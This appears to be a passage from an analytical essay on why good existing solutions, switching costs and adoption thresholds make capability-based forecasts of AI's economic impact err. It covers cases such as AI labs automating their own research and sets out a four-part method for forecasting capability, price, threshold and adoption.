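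Rules can also favour established firms. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe domains. Joshua Gans replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) that this would rule out most start-ups and leave experiments to a few large organisations.

**AI can do the work of switching.** Earlier machines could not reorganize the factories that adopted them, but AI agents can write the software that connects them to a firm's records. This should lower switching costs most in office work. In Svanberg and colleagues' estimates, cheaper engineering alone made only a modest difference because data and running costs remained, but renting a model removes much of those costs too.

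Reorganising people is harder. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the example of a developer who writes code twice as fast but still waits for reviews, meetings and other teams. Imas and his co-authors later argued, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, that the timing of AI's effects may depend on two thresholds: competence at individual tasks and the ability to coordinate work within a firm. If AI crosses the second, it could take over much of the reorganising that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow, though it still could not change a union contract or a licensing law.

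The strongest reply on cost is that one system can serve a whole economy. This raises the share of vision work worth automating from 23% to 88%, and the productivity gain in Acemoglu's formula from 0.7% to 2.5%. The reply is weakest where each customer needs something different, or where the law requires a person to do the work, as in radiology.

**Falling prices can trigger many adoptions at once if firms' break-even prices are close together.** Suppose 1,000 firms would each buy a system once it reached their break-even price, and those prices are spread evenly across the roughly ten doublings between $1,000 and $1 million. If the system's price halves every year, about 100 firms adopt each year. But if the firms all do similar work and break even between $8,000 and $16,000, they all adopt within a single year, after several years in which the falling price had no visible effect.

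Svanberg and colleagues' estimates look more like the first case, because firm sizes vary so much. The second is more likely within a single industry. A shock can have the same result with no change in the technology. Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid working days in 2019 and more than 60% in May 2020, when offices closed, though video calls had hardly improved. The figure was still above a quarter in 2023, so for many employees the office stopped being good enough once they had been made to try working from home.

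### Whether the error has a direction

A forecaster who ignores good existing solutions will always overestimate economic impact. If only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating and the forecaster assumes all of them are, the forecast will be more than four times too high.

Other mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster uses Acemoglu's inputs but assumes that firms will automate every exposed task, and so predicts a gain of 2.9%. If AI improves enough over the decade to double both the number of exposed tasks and the saving on each, while the share worth automating stays at 23%, the true gain is 2.7%. That is close to the forecast because the forecaster underestimated AI's improvement by about as much as they overestimated adoption.

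Underestimates of AI seem common at the moment. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. People can also underestimate adoption, as British firms did with their own use of AI. According to a much-repeated story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s that about 900,000 Americans would have mobile phones by 2000. The actual number was over 100 million. Early mobile phones were heavy and expensive compared with landlines, which worked well.

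Good existing solutions therefore bias one part of a forecast, and the forecast as a whole can be too high or too low. The bias ranges from almost nothing for penicillin to decades for small-town telephone exchanges, so dividing every capability-based forecast by a fixed number would not remove it. There is also no good way yet to measure the total error. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few forecasts old enough to check.

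The argument is most useful against forecasts that cover a few years, concern existing tasks, and don't estimate adoption separately. A forecaster who has already applied a discount like Acemoglu's 23% risks underestimating the impact by keeping that discount fixed while the price of AI falls.

### Effects that need little adoption

All these estimates assume that AI affects the economy by spreading through it. Some effects need only one user.

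On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

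Mathematicians had worked on this problem for decades without solving it, so there was no existing solution that could be good enough. There is also no switching cost, because anyone can read the proof without using AI, and a second solution would add little. Surveys of AI use would record the event as one company using AI in one week.

The proof's direct economic effect is probably close to zero. Engineers who design aircraft already calculate airflow with simulation software, and the proof doesn't make those simulations cheaper or more accurate. The result matters a great deal to mathematicians and to anyone judging what AI can do, but it isn't evidence that Acemoglu's figure is too low.

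Cryptography is a better example of a large practical effect. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards sooner, in the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

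The old cryptography was good enough because nobody was known to be able to break it. Two companies' internal tests changed that for everyone who relies on the affected algorithms. Suppose replacing its encryption would cost a bank the equivalent of $50,000 a year, and a successful attack would cost it $1 million. If the chance of a successful attack is 1% a year, the expected annual loss is $10,000 and the bank is right to wait. If a published weakness raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss is $100,000 and the bank should switch, even if it never uses AI.

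Slow switching usually delays the effects of a new technology, but here it would make them worse. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST proposed allowing some of the older cryptographic algorithms until 2035. Every organisation still using an algorithm when an attacker learns to break it is exposed, and the attacker can adopt AI without anyone's agreement.

AI research is a third case, because the companies that build the models can also be the first to use them. The United States spends about 3.5% of its GDP on research and development. If AI halved that cost, Hulten's theorem would give a one-off gain of about 1.75%. This excludes the effect of the extra discoveries on the rest of the economy, which is why Korinek and colleagues model innovation separately. Most discoveries still have to compete with existing solutions. A new drug that AI finds has to pass clinical trials, and then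 doctors have to prefer it to the one they already prescribe.

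## Whether good incumbents mislead forecasts of when capabilities arrive

Existing drugs can delay the day when doctors routinely prescribe a medicine that AI has designed, but they cannot delay the design.

Good incumbent solutions can delay a milestone stated as use or income ("AI that does X for most firms", or "AI that earns $100 billion a year from X"), because customers have to prefer the system to what they already have. They could delay a milestone stated as an ability ("AI that can do X") only indirectly, because a system reaches it by passing a test. This could happen if AI companies earn too little to pay for computing power or if their systems get too little practice at real work.

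### What forecast questions ask for

Many forecast questions depend on both what AI can do and how much people use it. The table lists some recent ones. Several come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first results, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later ones. The labour question is from the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss. The programmers question is from *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario.

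| Question | Answer | What it requires besides ability |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours? | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | Nothing |
| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? | 60% chance | Nothing |
| When will AI outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job? | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 | A product on sale, a limit on price and the panel's agreement |
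| When would a leading AI company rather lose its human programmers than its AI? | One forecaster gives a 60% chance by January 2030 | A comparison with the programmers |
| When will machines fully automate labour? | 2116 | Employers who use them |

On the questions about ability alone, AI has moved faster than the panel expected. In the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert thought that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled the Millennium question in September 2026, fourteen years before its deadline. Good incumbents cannot explain these surprises, because they would make capabilities arrive later than forecast.

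The 2050 and 2047 dates come from a more complicated question. To count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

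The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the year by which AGI is more likely than not comes later, when 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional estimates were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two gives about 2057. This is rough, because it treats a group's median answers as one person's views.

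The price limit has the opposite effect. An AI that costs five times as much as an employee would meet the definition, but few firms would replace a good employee with it unless its work was much better or faster. AGI in this sense could exist for years before most employers had a reason to buy it.

Requiring the panel to agree can make forecasts depend on how widely AI is used, since panellists who see little AI in ordinary workplaces may doubt that AGI exists. Questions about what a panel will say are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* and the report it announced after readers pointed out such an error.

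The programmers question defines its milestone, which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calls an Automated Coder, by comparing AI with the incumbent, human programmers. A company that already has both can compare them without counting a switching cost, so the milestone is closer to ability than to use. OpenAI asked 101 of its staff a similar question, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best AI agents for three months. On that scale, an Automated Coder would be worth all of a team's programmers.

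The forecast date for full automation of labour, which depends on adoption, seems to be the least firmly held. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median forecast moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart. Their median for machines that can outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Nothing happened in that year that could have sped up adoption by 48 years, so respondents probably had only a vague idea of how long it would take.

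### Whether slow adoption deprives AI of money

Training a stronger model usually takes more computing power, which somebody has to pay for. Suppose a capability needs eight times as much computing power as today's models use. If developers double their computing power every year, they will have enough in three years. If good incumbents hold down sales and this stretches the doubling time to 18 months, developers will need four and a half years, so the capability itself will arrive a year and a half later.

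Sales are not disappointing at present. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reached $65 billion in July, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures collected by Willison (2026). Most firms still use AI lightly, but programmers and a few thousand large customers use enough to bring in a lot of money.

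Investors have also paid in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the stock market filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year, so money is not limiting its progress now.

Recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model ability rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Few firms used AI heavily in that period.

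The argument may matter more later, because investors are paying for adoption they expect but have not yet seen. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 times its annualised revenue in July. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, more than its whole revenue at July's rate. Growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again. If most work outside programming stayed with good incumbents for several years, companies with commitments like these would have to cut back.

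Older, cheaper AI could be one of those incumbents. The Financial Times story that Willison quotes was about Anthropic's best model struggling to attract users while cheaper tools did well. A customer whose current model writes good enough emails has little reason to pay for a better one, so developers can earn less by training it.

### Whether AI has to practise on the job

AI companies with plenty of money might still lack the right data. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues against the idea that a laboratory could automate AI research and then quickly produce AI that is better than people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

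Reed starts from the claim that AI, like people, gets good at what it practises. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of somebody doing the work step by step. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not help with jobs that have no recorded examples. Programming is the main exception, because the code itself is online.

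Reed then argues that companies cannot fill the gap with simulations. Researchers would need to know whether a success in simulation would also be a success in reality, and often they can't tell even for code. On one well-known programming benchmark, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Success is even harder to judge in many other jobs, because it depends on what customers, voters or opponents do, and nobody knows that in advance. An AI that has improved only against a restaurant benchmark may not be able to run a restaurant. Reed concludes that AI can become good at most work only by doing it in the real economy.

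If he is right, an industry with a satisfactory way of working could keep AI out, so AI would get no practice there and would remain worse than the people already doing the job. A forecaster who extrapolated from progress in programming would then expect AI to match them sooner than it would.

Reed considers several replies:

- **AI could learn on the job.** A system that learned as quickly as a capable new employee would not need years of practice in advance. Reed answers that researchers could not tell which way of learning was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on.
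- **Laboratories could do the work themselves.** An AI company could open factories and record its workers. Reed accepts this, but thinks it would be slow and expensive.

A commenter on the essay also argues that models sometimes improve suddenly. In grokking, a model that seems only to have memorised its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones. Nobody knows how much data would produce such a jump across most kinds of work, so the argument gives more reason to doubt Reed's confidence than to favour a particular date.

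The commenter's other reply is stronger. AI can get practice without being used everywhere, because it can start in industries where deployment is easy, such as online business software. An AI company might learn to handle insurance claims using records shared by a few insurers, long before most insurers change anything. AI probably needs far less use to learn than to affect the economy.

The argument therefore matters more for some abilities than others. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so the Navier–Stokes result needed no customers. Negotiating a merger is much harder to check automatically, so customers matter more there. Eli Lifland, who contributed forecasts to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, guesses that allowing for data shortages would lengthen his timelines "a bit".

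### AI research, where the maker is also the customer

Reed notes that AI companies are their own customers for coding, so they can practise without persuading anyone else. An AI laboratory makes the system, decides whether to use it, and judges how well it worked. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports the coding figure from Anthropic's stock market filing. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's figure for research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's.

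| Measure | Laboratory | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude | Anthropic | Over 90% (September 2026) | |
| Research and development work led by Claude | Anthropic | 26% (August 2026) | Under 1% (February) |
| Tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished unaided | OpenAI | 46% (October 2026) | 23% (March) |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours that agents finished unaided | OpenAI | 35% (October 2026) | 13% (March) |
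| Success unaided at monitoring training runs | OpenAI | 79% (August to October 2026) | |
| Success unaided at writing code that serves models to users | OpenAI | 25% (August to October 2026) | |

Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" a task if Claude completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. It weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so some of the improvement could come from choosing tasks better.

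The incumbents in these laboratories are some of the best programmers and researchers in the world, but they are scarce and expensive, and their time is very valuable to a company racing its competitors. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than most programmers earn. The bakery with the camera needed AI to be cheaper than a person, but OpenAI is apparently willing to pay for both the researchers and the AI.

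Almost everything else makes switching easy in an AI laboratory. The laboratory can fix the tool, staff can test most of the output by running it, and nobody has to convince a sceptical customer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everybody at OpenAI used Codex, its agent for coding and other work, while use outside the company was lower and more uneven. The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI produced 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, so programmers alone don't explain the difference.

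People still do the work that agents are worst at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

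Such bottlenecks limit how much faster research can go. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's records, measured progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Claude presumably also helps with work that people lead, and agents do extra work that nobody would have given a person. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to measuring the share of work done by AI because having AI changes what work a company does.

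The laboratories' own judgments are harder to correct for, because their incentives point both ways. A high figure impresses investors, while a low one can keep a model below a threshold in the company's own safety policy. In August Anthropic published a document stating that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers can't check either view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

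These figures weaken the case that good existing solutions delay AI capabilities. A few laboratories can use AI to improve AI while the rest of the economy keeps working as before, at least for capabilities they can test in-house.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do. He was predicting how much AI would be used to write code, and most listeners took him to mean code in general.

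Read as a claim about the whole industry, Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 was wrong. Google and Microsoft each put AI's share of their new code at roughly 30% that spring, and there was no sign of 90% across the industry by September. Amodei said that autumn that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic. Others disputed this, partly because the share depends on whether one counts all the code that AI produces or only the code that a company keeps. According to a guess in a post published by Redwood Research in October 2025, even a true 90% would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

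According to Anthropic's filing, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions by September 2026. The forecast therefore came true within 18 months at one firm, though that firm makes Claude.

Good incumbents only partly explain why Amodei's forecast was wrong elsewhere. In METR's early-2025 experiment, the tools did not yet help experienced developers on projects they knew well, so Amodei was also too optimistic about what the tools could do. Firms that could have benefited still needed time to adopt them, and a forecast based on what a laboratory's own staff were doing could easily overlook that delay.

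### Reading slow use as a lack of ability

An AI ability can arrive with hardly any visible effect. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, holding a conversation that people mistake for a human's, and that "not much about the world changed". Some sceptics in 2025 were therefore mistaken to argue that AI could do very little intellectual work because it was not visibly replacing workers or raising their output.

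How much a forecaster should learn from slow use depends on the incumbent. Suppose somebody thinks there is an even chance that AI can do a task well, and then finds after two years that hardly anyone uses it for that task. If AI cannot do the task, low use is certain. If it can, low use still has some probability *p*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that AI can do the task is now:

> *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

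If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a capability exists and then learns that nobody has adopted it, how far that chance should fall depends on *p*, the probability that people would not have adopted it even if it existed. If the existing solution is as good as a wall switch, *p* might be 90%, and the chance falls only to 47%. If it is as poor as the treatments before penicillin, *p* might be 10%, and the chance falls to 9%. Lack of adoption is therefore strong evidence that the capability is missing only when the existing solution is poor.

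The number of telephone operators in 1925 was a poor measure of what automatic switches could do, and the number of radiologists is a poor measure of how well software reads scans. It is better to test the technology directly or see whether people with the worst alternatives use it.

### Forecasting four things separately

A forecaster can avoid both errors by making separate forecasts of capability, price, threshold and adoption. Suppose the question is when firms will use AI to check invoices from their suppliers, a job that clerks now do for $4 an invoice. The forecaster might estimate:

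1. **Capability:** AI will match a clerk's accuracy in 2027.
2. **Price:** each check will cost $8 in 2027, including a person's time on doubtful cases, and the price will halve every year.
3. **Threshold:** changing over costs a firm the equivalent of $20,000 a year, so the new price has to be low enough to cover that too.
4. **Adoption:** once switching pays, a fifth of the remaining firms will switch each year as their software contracts end.

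| Invoices a year | Switching cost per invoice | Price at which switching pays | Year the price gets there | Half of such firms have switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.20 | $3.80 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 10,000 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 5,000 | $4.00 | $0 | Never | Never |

Someone forecasting adoption from capability alone would expect these firms to switch in 2027. That is two years too early for a firm with 10,000 invoices, and it takes until 2032 for half of such firms to switch.

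With separate estimates, a forecaster can also see which mistakes matter. If AI matched the clerk in 2026 instead of 2027 and prices followed the same path, it would cost $16 a check in 2026 and no firm would switch any sooner. If AI agents halved the cost of switching, firms with 5,000 invoices would start switching in 2029 instead of never. For this job, a forecaster should spend more effort on switching costs than on benchmark scores.

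Like the inputs to Acemoglu's formula, the four estimates are not independent. If a forecaster gives each of four conditions a 70% chance of holding by a certain date and multiplies them, the result is 24%. If the conditions rise and fall together, the true chance could be as high as 70%. A safer method is to work through a few complete scenarios, such as fast and slow progress in AI, and estimate all four chances again for each.

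More inputs also give a forecaster more room to reach the answer they wanted. One protection is to write down each estimate and score it separately. In the invoice example, anyone could check the capability estimate in 2027 and the price estimate each year after that, but they would have to wait until the 2030s to check the adoption estimate. Scoring the early parts would show sooner whether a forecaster tends to be wrong about the machines or about their potential buyers.
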